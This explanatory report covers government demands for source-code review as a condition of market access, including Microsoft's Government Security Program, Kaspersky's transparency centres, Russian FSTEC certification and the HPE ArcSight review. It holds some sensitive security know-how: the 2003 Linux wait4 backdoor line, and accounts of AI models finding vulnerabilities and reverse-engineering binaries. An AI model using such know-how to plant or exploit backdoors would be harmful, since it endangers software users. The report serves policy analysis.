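# Source-code disclosure to foreign governments as a condition of market access

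## Why governments ask to read source code, and how they are allowed to

Source-code disclosure to foreign governments means letting another state's experts inspect the human-readable instructions behind a commercial technology product, usually in return for permission to sell it there. Microsoft, IBM, SAP and McAfee have all allowed such inspections. The host government is the one that makes inspection a condition of sale, and the home government is that of the state where the vendor is based. Often the two spy on each other, so the host wants to inspect the code and the home government would rather it did not. The practice is also a precedent for the newer question of how far an AI developer should open a model to a foreign state that asks.

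### Source code, binaries and backdoors

Source code is what programmers write. In a primer for trade negotiators, part of CEPR's *Addressing Impediments to Digital Trade*, Cosmina Dorobantu, Florian Ostmann and Christina Hitrova give a five-line example. It prompts the user for their age and, if the answer is 18 or more, displays a message that they can vote in UK elections. A reader with no training can more or less follow it, but large commercial products run to millions of lines, and reading them requires knowing what to look for.

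In 2003 someone broke into a server that held a copy of the code for the open-source operating system Linux and added two lines to a function called wait4. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* explains that the lines looked like a routine check that returns an error when a program calls the function in a forbidden way. But they contained `current->uid = 0` where a programmer would normally write `current->uid == 0`. In C, `==` tests whether the current user's number is zero, while `=` sets it to zero, which on Linux is the number for "root", the account that may do anything. Any program that called wait4 with a particular unusual combination of options would have gained control of the machine.

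That is a backdoor, a hidden way into a product that someone put there on purpose. If a programmer had dropped the second equals sign by accident, the identical line would have been a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use and that is usually left there by mistake. A reviewer cannot tell the two apart from the code alone. Larry McVoy, the developer who raised the alarm, noticed the change because it had no record of approval. In an exchange preserved in Ladd (2003), *Re: BK2CVS problem*, he admitted that he had missed the single equals sign until a colleague queried the line. A foreign reviewer who receives finished code cannot check for a record of approval unless the vendor also opens its development records.

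Most customers receive only the binary, the machine-readable program that a compiler produces from the source code. The compiler discards the names programmers gave to functions and variables, merges some functions into others and reorders instructions for speed. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, planted small backdoors in open-source server programs and compiled them. One backdoor, which passes an outsider's text to the system as a command, appears in the binary as rows of two-digit codes. A decompiler, a tool that reconstructs something like source code, turns these into lines full of labels such as FUN_00130550 and bVar49. The binaries often held hundreds or thousands of functions, and the backdoor might be a dozen lines in one function.

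A government that buys a foreign firewall or operating system has good reason to worry that it has been tampered with. Carnegie Endowment (2019) lists inserting backdoors and weakening encryption standards among the commonly known ways governments and companies tamper with technology. In Microsoft's (2003) announcement of its new source-code programme for governments, the head of Atlas, the Russian organisation that signed up, said that the lack of source code had limited Russian authorities' desire to use the company's products.

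Analyzing a program without its source code has become easier in the past year. In February 2026, the best AI model that Grabowski and colleagues tried solved 49% of their tasks, and the models raised false alarms on 28% of clean programs. Later that year, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model solved 88.0% of the tasks in a benchmark on working out a binary's core logic without the source, and 99.2% within four attempts. Vendors can still make the analysis harder. Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026) describes protections that scramble a program's structure and keep parts of it encrypted until it runs. In one set of its tests, which used models older than Astra, the most expensive attempts were mostly on protected programs that the model never cracked. Working out what a program does is also easier than certifying that it does nothing else, which is what a suspicious buyer wants.

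### One reading, two uses

Access to the source makes the search for backdoors much more manageable, but a reviewer has to examine every way an outsider might get in, and many of these are accidental flaws. The reviewer can report a flaw to the vendor, which benefits all its customers, or say nothing to the vendor and pass it to colleagues whose job is to break into computers. In Russia, the same agency may do both the reviewing and the hacking. *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017), a Reuters investigation published by Fortune, describes the Federal Security Service as a regulator that approves technology products and also, according to the US government, as a participant in major hacking operations.

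When a government reviews a vendor's source code, the vendor gets a sale and the government gets some assurance, but other countries that run the same software bear part of the risk and have no say in the arrangement. Fortune (2017) reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise let a Russian defence agency review ArcSight, a program that the Pentagon used to guard its networks. Rob Joyce, the White House cyber security coordinator, called such disclosure requirements "problematic" for security and for intellectual property.

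The digital-rights group EFF objected to the alarm over Russian reviews. It argued that reading code is ordinary good practice, which EFF itself follows with software it uses, and that a product is not safe if its safety depends on keeping its code secret. This is a strong argument for publishing code, because defenders can then read it too. It is weaker for private reviews, where one government learns about the flaws and defenders elsewhere do not.

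AI has also increased what reviewers can learn from source code. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave an AI model the source code of open-source projects, had separate copies of the model examine separate files, and reported thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, some of them decades old. But AI has also made source code less necessary to attackers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes that newer model finding a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device by reverse-engineering its system software, without the source code. How much the source code still helps has to be measured, and the answer will probably keep changing. But a state that can give such a model a product's entire source code learns far more than a few engineers reading it on a screen for a week, so the terms of review now matter more.

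### How much the vendor gives up

The most limited form of access is a read-only web portal, where approved officials can page through and search the code but cannot run or download it. A portal therefore permits static analysis, which means studying code without running it, but not dynamic analysis, which means watching it run. Dorobantu, Ostmann and Hitrova consider static analysis alone insufficient for very complex software.

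A supervised visit gives the reviewer more. It takes place in a clean room, a space controlled by the vendor where reviewers may read code but not copy or remove it. Some vendors keep a permanent site for this, called a transparency centre. Reviewers may be able to run tests and question engineers, and the vendor can watch them do it. SAP received Russian reviewers at a secure facility in Germany, according to a person who spoke to Reuters, and Cisco said it searches code for exploitable flaws before showing it to reviewers. A clean room prevents bulk copying, but it does much less to stop a reviewer from leaving with knowledge of a single flaw, which can be small enough to memorise. Anyone who had spotted the missing equals sign in wait4, for example, could have remembered it without copying any code.

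When an accredited test laboratory reviews the source code, the vendor loses control over who reads it. The laboratory is a company that the host government licenses and the vendor hires, and it reports to the regulator. The review may still happen in a clean room. Alexey Markov, who ran the Moscow laboratory Echelon, told Reuters that his engineers worked in rooms that the vendors controlled. The main weakness is that the laboratory may not be independent of the state that licenses it, and Symantec pulled out of Russian reviews for that reason.

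Escrow is the first form in which the vendor hands over a complete copy of the code. A neutral third party holds the copy and releases it only on events named in the contract, typically the vendor's bankruptcy or failure to maintain the product. Escrow protects a buyer against abandonment, but it does little about backdoors because nobody reads the code before its release. It also creates one more place from which someone could steal the code.

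The last option is for the company to hand over a copy of the code. The host government's experts can then compile the program, run any tool on it for as long as they like, and share it with other agencies. The CEPR primer notes that procurement terms can go further and assign the intellectual property to the buyer. At this point, a security review becomes hard to distinguish from industrial policy. Joyce called mandatory inspection a protectionist effort by certain regimes, and eSecurity Planet's *China to Require Backdoors in Foreign Hardware, Software* quotes a critic of Chinese demands who expected source-code sharing to end in piracy.

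Reading the source code shows nothing about the delivered product unless someone also proves binary equivalence, meaning that the binary on sale was built from the reviewed code. A reviewer with a full copy of the source and the vendor's exact build tools can attempt that proof, but a reviewer who can only view the code through a portal cannot. British inspectors of Huawei's equipment had a good deal of trouble establishing binary equivalence.

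### Invitation or condition of sale

Some vendors offer governments access to source code without a legal requirement to do so. Microsoft's 2003 programme, for example, was free and optional for governments. Such offers may not be entirely voluntary, since a large customer can pressure a vendor by hesitating to buy. But a vendor that declines loses only the customers who object, while one that refuses a legal condition of sale can lose the whole market. US trade lawyers and officials told Reuters that Russian regulators could respond to a refusal by delaying approval indefinitely or denying it.

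Legal conditions also differ in reach. Some bind everyone who sells a type of product in the country. According to the software trade group BSA, in an account reproduced by the intellectual-property campaign group KEI, Nigeria's 2014 technology guidelines would have required source-code disclosure as a condition of doing business. In January 2026, Reuters reported that India had proposed requiring smartphone makers to share source code as part of a package of 83 security standards (carried by Dawn as *India proposes requiring smartphone makers to share source code with govt*, 2026). Accounts of the proposal conflict. According to Business Recorder, India's IT ministry denied that it was considering seeking source code but did not comment on the documents Reuters had cited. The industry body MAIT said, in a report republished by LexisNexis (2026), that officials had deleted the source-code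 wording from the telecom security requirements the previous June.

Other conditions apply only to vendors that sell to the state. Prilliadi's (2025) survey of South-East Asia lists Indonesia's public procurement rules as an example. This demand is milder, because a vendor can refuse it and still sell to private customers. It is also easier to defend, because a ministry buying software for its own network is acting as any careful buyer would. Governments make the same demand at home. The United States audits source code in limited instances under defence contracts and other sensitive government work, according to a Reuters report carried by Fortune.

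These demands come before a product is sold, whereas courts and regulators in many countries can order a company to produce code after an accident or a suspected offence. Dorobantu, Ostmann and Hitrova regard the latter power as well established, and review before sale as comparatively rare. One of their examples, a lawsuit over a 2007 crash, shows how much a review's results depend on who does it. Engineers from NASA, the US space agency, found 7,134 violations of a coding standard in Toyota's software, and two later experts found 81,514. A violation is not necessarily a flaw, but a government's report that it found nothing is of little use unless the government also states how thoroughly it looked.

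### What outsiders can know

Vendors' documents describe the access they offer but seldom what reviewers did with it. Russian certification records name products and laboratories but give no findings. Published inspection reports do give findings, but the detailed ones all concern Huawei in the United Kingdom. The other sources are press investigations, the public record of security incidents, experiments on how people and machines find flaws, and the texts of laws and trade agreements.

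Non-disclosure agreements cover most of the rest. Markov cited one when Reuters asked him about Symantec, and Microsoft let each government decide whether to make its participation public. The known cases are therefore those that a government chose to publish or a journalist uncovered, and they may not be typical. None of the US officials who spoke to Reuters in 2017 could point to a hack that a review had made possible. This is some evidence that reviews have not led to hacks, but an attacker who learned of a flaw in a clean room would leave the same traces as one who found it another way.

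For years even the American military did not require its suppliers to tell it about foreign reviews of their code. In December 2017 the Pentagon told a senator that it was "exploring the feasibility" of such a requirement, Firstpost reported. Congress then included one in the defence act for 2019. More than six years later, according to the law firm Steptoe, the Pentagon proposed a rule to implement it. Suppliers would have to record in a database any review of relevant code that they had allowed or promised a foreign government since August 2013.

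## What vendors' own programmes offer: Microsoft and Kaspersky

In January 2003 Microsoft launched a programme that lets national governments read the source code of Windows to judge its security. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, made a similar offer in October 2017, soon after the US government banned its products from federal computers. Both companies have published a good deal about their programmes. These documents are reasonable evidence of what reviewers are allowed to do, but because they mostly describe the offer, they are poor evidence of how governments have used it.

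### From the courtroom to the Government Security Program

Eight months before Microsoft launched its programme, it was arguing against disclosure in a US federal court. Nine states and the District of Columbia wanted tougher antitrust penalties than the federal government had settled for. These included disclosing more of Microsoft's APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls on another, and its protocols, the rules by which programs exchange messages. Jim Allchin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's platforms, testified that sharing such information with competitors could damage national security, because the American armed forces in Afghanistan and elsewhere ran Windows. *Allchin* (Carlson, 2002) also reported his admission that one protocol, part of a component called Message Queuing, contained a coding mistake, and that disclosing it would put the businesses that used it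 at risk. According to eWeek's *Gates Paints Dire Scenario*, Bill Gates had told the same court that the states' plan could force Microsoft to give code to people whom US law forbids to see it.

Microsoft announced the Government Security Program on 14 January 2003. The first signatories were NATO and Atlas, which signed with the authority of Russia's Federal Agency for Governmental Communication and Information. At the time, Microsoft was in talks with more than 20 other countries.

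Most of Gates's objection does not apply to the new programme. The states wanted Microsoft to open interfaces and protocols to commercial rivals on terms set by a court, whereas under the programme Microsoft chose who could read the code and made them sign a licence. Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* names the countries under US embargo that could not join: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Microsoft also looked at each country's laws and record on intellectual property, which left about 60 eligible.

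Allchin's concern that describing a protocol can expose a coding mistake also applies to showing someone the code. In 2002 Microsoft had its developers stop new work for six weeks to look for problems in old code. They presumably fixed some, but are unlikely to have fixed them all. Computerworld New Zealand reported that a Microsoft security expert said in a deposition that the company needed to withhold only Windows' cryptographic keys and their locations. Allchin told the court he disagreed. The 2003 programme was safe if the expert was right, but carried a real risk if Allchin was. Allchin's testimony and the programme's launch each suited Microsoft's business at the time, so together they are weak evidence of how dangerous disclosure is.

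The business reason for the launch was Linux, whose source code any government could already read and compile. In June 2002 the German government had said it would move towards Linux and signed a support contract with IBM. *Microsoft Launches Government Security Program* (Galli, 2003) counted more than 75 earlier government customers with similar arrangements and listed Linux users in the governments of China, Singapore and Australia. Craig Mundie, Microsoft's chief technology officer, spoke of security and did not mention Linux when he announced the programme. But Otto Schily, the German interior minister, had praised Linux for giving the state "more independence as a large software customer", a benefit that read-only access to Windows source code cannot match.

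Microsoft already gave some government users source code for their own support and development work. According to Route Fifty, Austria's interior ministry was the first agency to join that scheme, in December 2001. The 2003 programme was about security and covered Windows 2000, Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. Participants read the code through a review tool and could visit Microsoft for one or two weeks to see how it developed and tested its products. They could not alter, recompile or disclose the code. Because they could not recompile it, they could not prove that it matched the software Microsoft shipped. Microsoft could enforce the ban on disclosure only if it found out about a breach and was willing to confront a government over it. Mundie expected to work with agencies whose main job was security, and a government did not have to use Windows to take part.

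### What a participant can do today

Microsoft's *Government Security Program* page puts membership at over 40 countries and international organisations, represented by more than 100 agencies. In 2016 the figures were almost 40 and almost 70, according to Microsoft's *New Beijing Transparency Center announced*. The programme has therefore added few countries in a decade, but many more agencies in member countries now have access.

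Most participants will start with Code Center Premium, a read-only web portal with selected source code for Windows, Office, SharePoint, Exchange and SQL Server. Microsoft suggests using it to understand how a feature works, review the company's coding practices, and look for or validate vulnerabilities. It therefore expects foreign agencies to search its code for flaws. Participants also get data about threats and vulnerabilities and a channel to Microsoft's security and response teams, through which they can easily report any flaws they choose to disclose.

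Microsoft typically requires agencies to review the code remotely before they visit a transparency centre. It describes the centres as controlled, secure facilities for "deep levels of source code inspection and analysis", but does not list the tools that visitors may use. Agencies can also ask for meetings with engineers.

Microsoft names only products that customers can install on their own machines. For its cloud services, the programme page offers technical documentation but does not mention source code. A cloud customer never receives a binary, so even a reviewer with the full source would have nothing to compare it with and would have to trust Microsoft about what its servers were running.

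### The centre in Beijing

China was among the first countries to join Microsoft's programme, and Microsoft had given the Chinese government access to source code since at least 2003. In September 2016 it announced a transparency centre in Beijing where government technicians could test and analyse its products. *Here's One Way Microsoft Is Trying To Improve Relations in China* (Vanian, 2016) presented the centre as an attempt to improve Microsoft's business relationship with the Chinese state. A few weeks later Fortune (2016) listed four centres worldwide, in Redmond, Brussels, Beijing and Singapore.

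In late 2024 Microsoft's website listed five centres, including one in China. It now lists four, and the one removed is almost certainly the Chinese one. In August 2025 a company spokesperson, David Cuddy, confirmed for the first time that Microsoft had shut its centres in China. He said they had "long been retired" and that nobody had visited one since 2019. The report, carried by Claims Journal (2025), gives no closing date or reason. At the time, Microsoft was restricting the early warnings about flaws that it sends to Chinese security companies under a separate partner programme, after suspected leaks from that programme.

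The Beijing centre therefore had visitors for about three years at most, and Microsoft kept listing a Chinese centre for about five years after the last visit. A vendor's list of centres is evidence that it once opened them, but weak evidence that they are still used.

The most likely explanation for the closure is that neither side had much use for the centre any longer, though Microsoft has not said so. China has promoted domestic software since 2017. The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China* reports that Microsoft and its joint ventures have shut at least 15 offices and companies there in the past five years, that Microsoft considered leaving altogether in 2023, and that China brought in just 1.5% of its global revenue. The Next Web's *Microsoft told Google it was overreacting in 2010* reports that by May 2026, five of six Chinese government procurement guides did not recommend Microsoft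 products. Two decades of access to the source code did not keep the Chinese state as a willing customer, but China wanted its own software industry anyway, so the case is not a clean test of code review. Company insiders blamed the loss of trust between Washington and Beijing, which code review cannot repair.

### Kaspersky opens its code

Kaspersky's difficulty from the start was distrust of the Russian government. The US Department of Homeland Security banned Kaspersky's software from federal agencies in 2017 because Russian intelligence could force the company to help spy on its customers. The department argued that the Russian government could exploit the software's access to federal systems with or without the company's cooperation.

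Press reports linked the change in American attitudes to one incident. An employee of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, had put the agency's hacking tools on home computers running Kaspersky's antivirus. The program detected the tools and sent their details to Kaspersky, and Russian spies allegedly learned of them. Meyer (2017) pointed out in *Kaspersky Really Wants People and Governments to Trust It Again* that most of these tools would have qualified as malware, so the program was doing more or less what antivirus software is for. A reviewer reading its source code might have found nothing wrong. It was unclear what had happened to the information after it reached the company.

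On 23 October 2017 Kaspersky announced its Global Transparency Initiative. The company promised an independent review of its source code by "an internationally recognized authority" early in 2018, three transparency centres by 2020, and rewards of up to $100,000 for outsiders who found flaws in its main products.

In May 2018 Kaspersky added a more ambitious plan to move two operations from Moscow to Zurich: the storage and processing of much of the data that its software collects from customers' computers, and what it called its assembly line. Moving the assembly line would let an outside organisation verify the finished software before customers received it. The same organisation would monitor which employees looked at customers' data. Meyer (2018), in *From Moscow to Zurich*, reported that Kaspersky wanted a new non-profit body to do this work for Kaspersky and any other company that joined.

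Kaspersky finished the data move in November 2020 for users in the EU, the United States, Canada and some Asia-Pacific countries. It now describes the move as the migration of part of its data-processing infrastructure, covering the suspicious and malicious files that users choose to share. The six "pillars" in its overview of the initiative do not include the non-profit supervisor, the part of the 2018 plan that came closest to checking each new release before it reached customers.

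The same overview lists 13 transparency centres: Zurich, Madrid, Rome, Utrecht, Istanbul, Riyadh, Kigali, Singapore, Kuala Lumpur, Tokyo, Seoul, São Paulo and Bogotá. Another Kaspersky page has an older list of 11, which still includes Woburn in the United States, where the company can no longer sell its antivirus software.

That second page sets out who may come and what they may ask for. Kaspersky admits government bodies responsible for cybersecurity, along with business customers and partners. It offers three levels of assessment and provides remote access for one of them, "blue piste", the name of an easy ski run. Visitors might ask to:

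- read the documents on how Kaspersky develops software securely, including its threat analysis and its security testing
- read the source code of every product that customers install on their own systems
- examine every version of the software and of the antivirus database updates
- rebuild the program from source and compare the result with the version on public release

The last item is a test of binary equivalence, which Microsoft's 2003 terms ruled out, so Kaspersky's offer is more generous on paper. It is also stricter about who may accept it, since Kaspersky says it will never admit intelligence or law-enforcement agencies that have the mandate or the ability to attack computers. This restriction is a sensible way to reduce the risk that reviewers will keep flaws for their own use, but it also excludes some of the people best qualified to find a well-hidden backdoor.

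### Visits and audits

Few figures are available on how much the centres are used. According to Kaspersky's *Five years of Transparency* (2023), the company had held briefings for nearly 60 "requesting parties", including regulators and businesses, by June 2023. The first centre had opened in November 2018 and there were nine by June 2023, so the network received about 13 parties a year. A briefing may not involve reading any code. Kaspersky described three centres then in preparation as places for briefings on its engineering and data practices. Until July 2023, it made only the code of its flagship products available for review.

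Kaspersky put the total cost of the initiative, including its other pillars, at $7.9 million. Over the same period of about five years, its reward scheme for outside researchers received 55 reports of minor vulnerabilities and paid out $77,450. The announcement gives no figure for flaws that visitors found at the centres. Visitors may have found none or reported none, or the company may have chosen not to publish the number.

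Outside audits are better documented. Kaspersky undergoes SOC 2 audits, a standard examination of a service company's internal controls. CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» прошла независимый аудит SOC 2* (2026) reported that the company had passed another in September. The previous one ran from August 2024 to July 2025 and covered the development and release of antivirus databases for Windows and Unix systems. In *Kaspersky-Warnung*, a set of letters that the company's European public affairs director sent in January 2026, Michels says that the auditors found the process secure against tampering. A separate certificate, under the security-management standard ISO 27001, covers how the company transmits and stores the files users send in.

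These audits make it less likely that an intruder or a rogue employee could tamper with an update. But Kaspersky describes the SOC 2 audit as a check that the process is "protected against unauthorized changes", which would not cover a change that the company's managers authorised on the orders of the Russian state.

### Why Washington rejected the safeguards

The United States first banned Kaspersky in federal agencies, then banned its antivirus and other cybersecurity software nationwide. The Commerce Department told the company of its plan in October 2023, and Kaspersky replied in January 2024 with counter-arguments and a list of safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) rejected them all as insufficient. Kaspersky could not make new agreements with US customers from 20 July 2024 or send updates to existing customers from 29 September.

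The department gave three reasons. First, much of Kaspersky's business is in Russia, where the law obliges companies to help the security services. According to the department, Kaspersky did not dispute that it was under Russian jurisdiction and had to comply with requests from the Federal Security Service. The company had offered to change its American operations and staffing, but employees in Russia would still have had access to the systems.

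The second reason was access to data. Antivirus software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and can access everything on the machine. Kaspersky argued that its staff in Russia could see only aggregated statistics or data that did not identify anyone. The department replied that these limits were internal policies that the company's leaders could change "at will", and that engineers could get round them by designing vulnerabilities into the source code. The move to Switzerland did not help much either. The public text lists the Swiss servers among the foreign interests that brought Kaspersky's sales within the department's powers.

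Third, the company could install malicious software or hold back updates. Kaspersky pointed to its safeguards against malicious code. The department answered that Kaspersky would not need to insert any, because it could tell Russian hackers which computers ran which software and which flaws its global scanning had found in other companies' products. Kaspersky could also delay sending chosen customers the signatures, or patterns, that antivirus software uses to recognise new malware.

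Source-code review would help with some of this. A reviewer might well find a vulnerability that an engineer had planted to get round the data policy, and the department complained that the proposed safeguards did not adequately address such flaws. But a reviewer can examine only existing code, and Kaspersky's engineers were writing more every day, mostly outside the United States. Review would not reveal the other dangers, because the code stays the same if a customer never receives a signature or an employee passes on a list of vulnerable computers.

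The department kept its detailed response to each proposal confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Kaspersky offered additional code review or why the department would have found it inadequate. It also set a very high bar, objecting that none of the measures against the data risk was "completely effective", which no security measure is. In its public reasons, the department relied on what Russia could make Kaspersky do and cited no occasion on which the company had done it. Probably no antivirus company with its engineers in Russia could have met that standard, however open it was.

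The exemptions fit this reading. Kaspersky may still sell Americans purely informational threat intelligence, training and consulting. These come from the same company under the same government, but they do not need a live connection to the core of the customer's computer.

### The German warning

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) reached a similar view two years earlier. On 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, it advised users to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. The BSI explains in its answers to the public that this was a recommendation, not a ban. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) observed that the agency had acted without proof of a concrete threat from the products.

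The BSI's *Virenschutzsoftware des Herstellers Kaspersky* (2022) bases its argument on how antivirus software works and identifies no flaw in the code. The software has sweeping permissions and must keep a permanent, encrypted connection to the manufacturer's servers, at least for updates, and customers cannot inspect what passes through it. They therefore have to trust the manufacturer and trust that it is free to act as it wishes. A Russian company might attack its customers willingly or under compulsion, or others might break into its systems and use them to attack customers without its knowledge.

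Kaspersky went to court within a week and lost twice. On 28 April 2022 the Higher Administrative Court in Münster found the warning lawful, proportionate and not politically motivated, according to the court's statement as translated in BornCity's *OLG court ruling*. These were urgent proceedings, in which judges examine a case only in outline. Germany's constitutional court declined to hear a further complaint because Kaspersky had not first taken the case through full proceedings in the lower courts (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Nichtannahmebeschluss*, 2022). Kaspersky had still not started any by February 2026, so no court has yet weighed the evidence in full.

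Kaspersky has instead lobbied, and in the January 2026 letters Michels argued that no security incident with its software anywhere had confirmed the BSI's fears in nearly four years of war. German law now requires the agency to remove a warning after six months unless there are still sufficient signs of danger. The letters cite the new audits and an Austrian study in which Kaspersky met or beat the industry benchmark on 57 of 60 criteria. They also quote from what Kaspersky says are the minutes of a BSI leadership meeting in December 2025. By this account, the department responsible for the warning proposed removing it, but the head of another department objected that a withdrawal would raise doubts for no reason and that the facts had not changed. The leadership agreed with the objection.

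If the quotations are fair, the remark about raising doubts is a poor reason for keeping a public warning, but the claim about unchanged facts is harder to dismiss. Kaspersky's evidence concerns its products and procedures, while the BSI worried that a hostile state could give the company orders, which Russia can still do. The clean record is some evidence against that risk, because a state at war had an obvious motive to use such a tool if it could. But a government might save such access for a greater need, or use it so sparingly that nobody noticed. The BSI told heise online's *Kaspersky* in February 2026 that it was maintaining the warning and that its reasons had not changed.

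It is hard to think of any document Kaspersky could produce that would change the grounds for the BSI's warning. It is fair to criticise the BSI for issuing a warning that a company can do nothing to lift, but vendors also have reason not to expect too much from a transparency centre. Kaspersky's German business has fallen by around 80%, according to *Der Spiegel* as cited in bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Kaspersky fights Western sanctions* (2026), and the company puts the damage to itself and its partners in the high hundreds of millions of euros.

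Other governments with the same access to the code have reached different conclusions. Spain's national cryptology centre has placed two Kaspersky products in the "high" security level of its catalogue, according to the company's letters. Italy, which has had a Kaspersky transparency centre in Rome, introduced rules in March 2022 for public bodies to replace the software or restrict its use. Canada removed it from government mobile devices in 2023, and Australia ordered it off government systems in 2025. Code review may have played a part in these decisions, since governments seldom publish what their reviewers find. But the German warning and the Italian rules both came within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that they were a response to Russia's conduct rather than to any change in Kaspersky's code.

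## What certification records and reporting show: Russia

Western companies that sold security software to the Russian state had much less say over the terms than Microsoft and Kaspersky did in their own programmes. The state set the requirements, and a government-licensed laboratory had to test the product, often by reading its source code, before a regulator would certify it. Most of what outsiders know about these reviews comes from three Reuters investigations.

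The June 2017 investigation, carried by Fortune, relied on a Russian regulator's published records and on interviews with US officials, company executives and trade lawyers. Reuters' *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* followed in October 2017 and dealt mainly with one product, ArcSight. For *Tech firms let Russia probe software widely used by US government* (January 2018), Reuters reporters reviewed hundreds of Russian regulatory records and US procurement documents to find out which American agencies used software that Russian laboratories had examined.

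### The two regulators

The Federal Security Service (FSB) approves products that contain encryption. The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC) certifies products that protect state secrets, other restricted government information or personal data. A vendor needs an FSTEC certificate to sell such products to the public sector.

FSTEC is part of the Defence Ministry. Its board includes senior officials from the General Staff, the FSB and the foreign intelligence service, according to *Pavlov’s Digital House*, an analysis by the private security firm Recorded Future. With this board, FSTEC would have little trouble passing laboratories' findings to the intelligence services, but the board's membership is not evidence that it does so, because the board mainly sets the budget and coordinates between departments.

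FSTEC's records list source-code reviews of 13 Western products from 1996 to 2013 and 28 in the three years before June 2017, an increase from less than one a year to about nine. Reuters linked the increase to the collapse in relations after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but new regulation probably contributed too. *Russian IT Security Certification Scheme* (Barabanov, Markov and Tsirlov, 2014), written by directors of the Moscow laboratory Echelon, describes the regulatory changes. A 1999 document already required laboratories to search source code for "undeclared" functions, which would include backdoors. Under the older rules, searching for vulnerabilities was optional, and only "zealots for certification" did it. From 2012, FSTEC introduced requirements based on the international standard Common Criteria that made searching for vulnerabilities compulsory. The paper also reports that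 more and more leading foreign developers were opening their code.

The official purpose was to make sure that foreign spy agencies had not hidden anything in the products. RUSSOFT's *Russian government to promote development of domestic IT security solutions* reports that Nikolay Nikiforov, the communications minister, also expected Russian companies to design security products faster because foreign suppliers, including SAP, Oracle and Cisco, had decided to disclose their source code. Imports then had about 95% of that market, and the state wanted to cut their share to 50% by 2025. A few supervised readings seem unlikely to help Russian programmers write rival products, so Nikiforov may have been exaggerating. But vendors could reasonably take his remark as a sign that the Russian government wanted to use their code for more than security checks.

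### From application to certificate

FSTEC's *Об утверждении Положения о системе сертификации средств защиты информации* (2018), the order that governs certification, took effect in August 2018, after the reviews that Reuters found. Certification still involved the same four parties that the Echelon directors had described in 2014: an applicant, usually the vendor; an accredited test laboratory; a certification body; and FSTEC. In 2014 there were 40 laboratories and nine certification bodies.

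The applicant chooses a laboratory, and the heads of both sign the application. FSTEC has 15 days to consider the application and may refuse it if FSTEC's database lists flaws in the product or if another agency has warned of a threat. The applicant pays for the tests, which gives the laboratory a commercial reason to keep vendors content, but it has a stronger reason to satisfy FSTEC because it cannot work without accreditation.

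The laboratory then picks a sample identical to the product on sale and records its checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters the program. It writes a test plan for the certification body to approve. If a foreign organisation helped to develop the product, FSTEC must also approve the plan, according to *FSTEK Certification*, a guide on ibtrans.ru by one of the laboratories.

Echelon's directors also describe their testing method in *Statistics of software vulnerability detection in certification testing* (Barabanov, Markov and Tsirlov, 2018). The laboratory sees source code only for some kinds of certificate. When it does, its engineers first trace which source files the vendor's build system compiles into the program, as a partial check of binary equivalence. An automated tool then marks dangerous constructions in the code, and the engineers turn these into a list of possible attacks.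 Finally they write the attacks and run them against a test installation to see which succeed, so a laboratory that follows this method ends up with working attacks as well as a list of flaws.

Before 2018, source-code reviews often took place in clean rooms abroad, such as SAP's in Germany or McAfee's in the United States. The 2018 order allows tests only at the laboratory or at the applicant's or manufacturer's premises in Russia. FSTEC may have made exceptions, but the rule as written removes one of the vendors' main safeguards, because a company has less control over a room in Russia than over one in Germany.

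If the product fails, the laboratory tells the applicant, who must correct the product and submit it for another test. The laboratory sends its records, including those of any repeat tests, to the certification body. The records then go to FSTEC, which issues the certificate and enters it in a state register. A certificate lasts at most five years. If the vendor adds or changes a security function during that time, a laboratory must take part in testing the change, so one certificate can lead to several inspections.

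### ArcSight and the Pentagon

ArcSight collects records of activity from the servers, firewalls and computers on a network, up to hundreds of thousands per second. It alerts analysts to suspicious patterns, such as many failed logins within a few seconds. The US Army, Navy and Air Force all used it, and it protected SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for exchanging classified information. In April 2017 the Pentagon's logistics agency wrote that ArcSight was so embedded that the agency could not consider competitors without overhauling its systems.

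Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which then owned ArcSight, wanted to sell it to Russia's public sector. In 2016 Echelon reviewed ArcSight's source code for FSTEC. According to HPE, the review took place at one of its research centres outside Russia, under close supervision, and no code left the premises. ArcSight's Russian users came to include the bank VTB and the state media group Rossiya Segodnya.

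The Pentagon agency that maintains the military's networks told Reuters that HPE had not disclosed the review to it, and no rule then obliged HPE to do so. HPE declined to say whether it had told the Pentagon. The agency had not asked for its own source-code review before buying ArcSight, and generally did not ask for one with off-the-shelf software.

HPE said that the Russian review had found no "backdoor vulnerabilities" and gave no further details. This answered Russia's question of whether American spies had hidden something in the product. HPE did not say whether Echelon had found any accidental flaws, which is what the Americans needed to know.

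### Three more products

In January 2018 Reuters added products from SAP, McAfee and Symantec, and found ArcSight in at least seven agencies outside the Pentagon.

| Product | What it does | Review | Some of its US government users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcSight (HPE) | Watches a network for signs of attack | 2016, by Echelon | Army, Navy, Air Force, Office of the Director of National Intelligence |
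| HANA (SAP) | Stores and analyses data | 2016 | State Department, Internal Revenue Service, NASA, Army |
| Security Information and Event Management (McAfee) | Watches a network for signs of attack | 2015, by Echelon | Treasury, Defense Security Service |
| Endpoint Protection (Symantec) | Antivirus | 2012 | Pentagon, FBI, Social Security Administration |

All four vendors said they had supervised the reviews in secure facilities. SAP banned recording devices and even pencils from the room. By the time of the report, Symantec and McAfee had stopped allowing such reviews, and ArcSight's new owner, Micro Focus, had sharply restricted them.

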